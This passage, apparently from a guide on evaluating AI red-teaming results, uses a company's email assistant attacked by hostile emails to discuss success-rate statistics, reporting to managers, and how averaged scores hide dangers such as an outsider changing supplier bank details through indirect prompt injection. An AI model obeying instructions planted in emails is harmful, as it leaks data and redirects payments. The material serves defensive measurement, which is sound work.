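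Sending each of the 20 emails 20 times would bring the number of attempts to 400. But if each email succeeded at the same rate as before, the interval based on the 20 emails wouldn't narrow. The extra attempts would only help the company judge whether the assistant has improved against those particular emails. To learn about hostile emails in general, the company needs more emails that differ from each other, such as 100 emails sent four times each.

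The company should use the same emails on both dates if it can. If it wrote 20 new ones in July and none resembled email A, the success rate could fall to zero even though the assistant had not improved.

### What to report to decision-makers

Managers who decide on budgets don't need every technique. For the company's assistant, a page with these figures would be enough:

- the success rate for each serious harm on the fixed set at both dates, with the number of attempts and the interval for the change
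- the success rate for each serious harm with current attacks
- coverage of the original list, with the results for new techniques given separately
- the serious weaknesses that remain open, with the person responsible for each and a date for fixing it

A note under the reported figures should list any changes to the system, the catalogue release or the judging rules. Without it, a manager can't tell whether two figures are comparable.

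Organisations often want to combine all this into one score, but a single score can improve while a dangerous new weakness appears. Suppose that between January and July the company gave its assistant a tool for updating supplier records:

| What the attacker achieves | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Hides an urgent email from the summary | 30% | 10% |
| Gets a false statement into the summary | 20% | 8% |
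| Obtains the employee's calendar | 10% | 4% |
| Obtains the contract prices | 12% | 5% |
| Changes a supplier's bank details | Impossible | 8% |
| Average | 18% | 7% |

The average has fallen by more than half, and every harm that was possible in January has become less likely. But an outsider can now redirect the company's payments, which nobody could do through the assistant before. Weighting each harm by its cost would help if the weights were right. The company would still have to tell its managers about the bank details, because a weighted score doesn't show which tool to restrict.

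Navigator can create the same problem within a single technique. It can show a combined score for a technique and its sub-techniques, which by default is the average. Suppose the company scores its controls from 0 to 100 and gives them 100 against direct prompt injection, 100 against the triggered variant and 0 against the indirect one. The average of 67 looks acceptable, but an outsider with an email address needs only the indirect variant to attack. Navigator also offers the minimum, which would be 0 here and is safer for spotting weaknesses.

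Managers may also receive a maturity rating, which measures how well an organisation works rather than how secure its systems are. M3TID, a model from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), has 15 components and gives organisations a repeatable way to track how well they use threat information. A company's rating could rise because its analysts started reading more incident reports. That may lead to better defences, but attempts to steal the contract prices would succeed at the same rate until somebody changed what the assistant can search or send.
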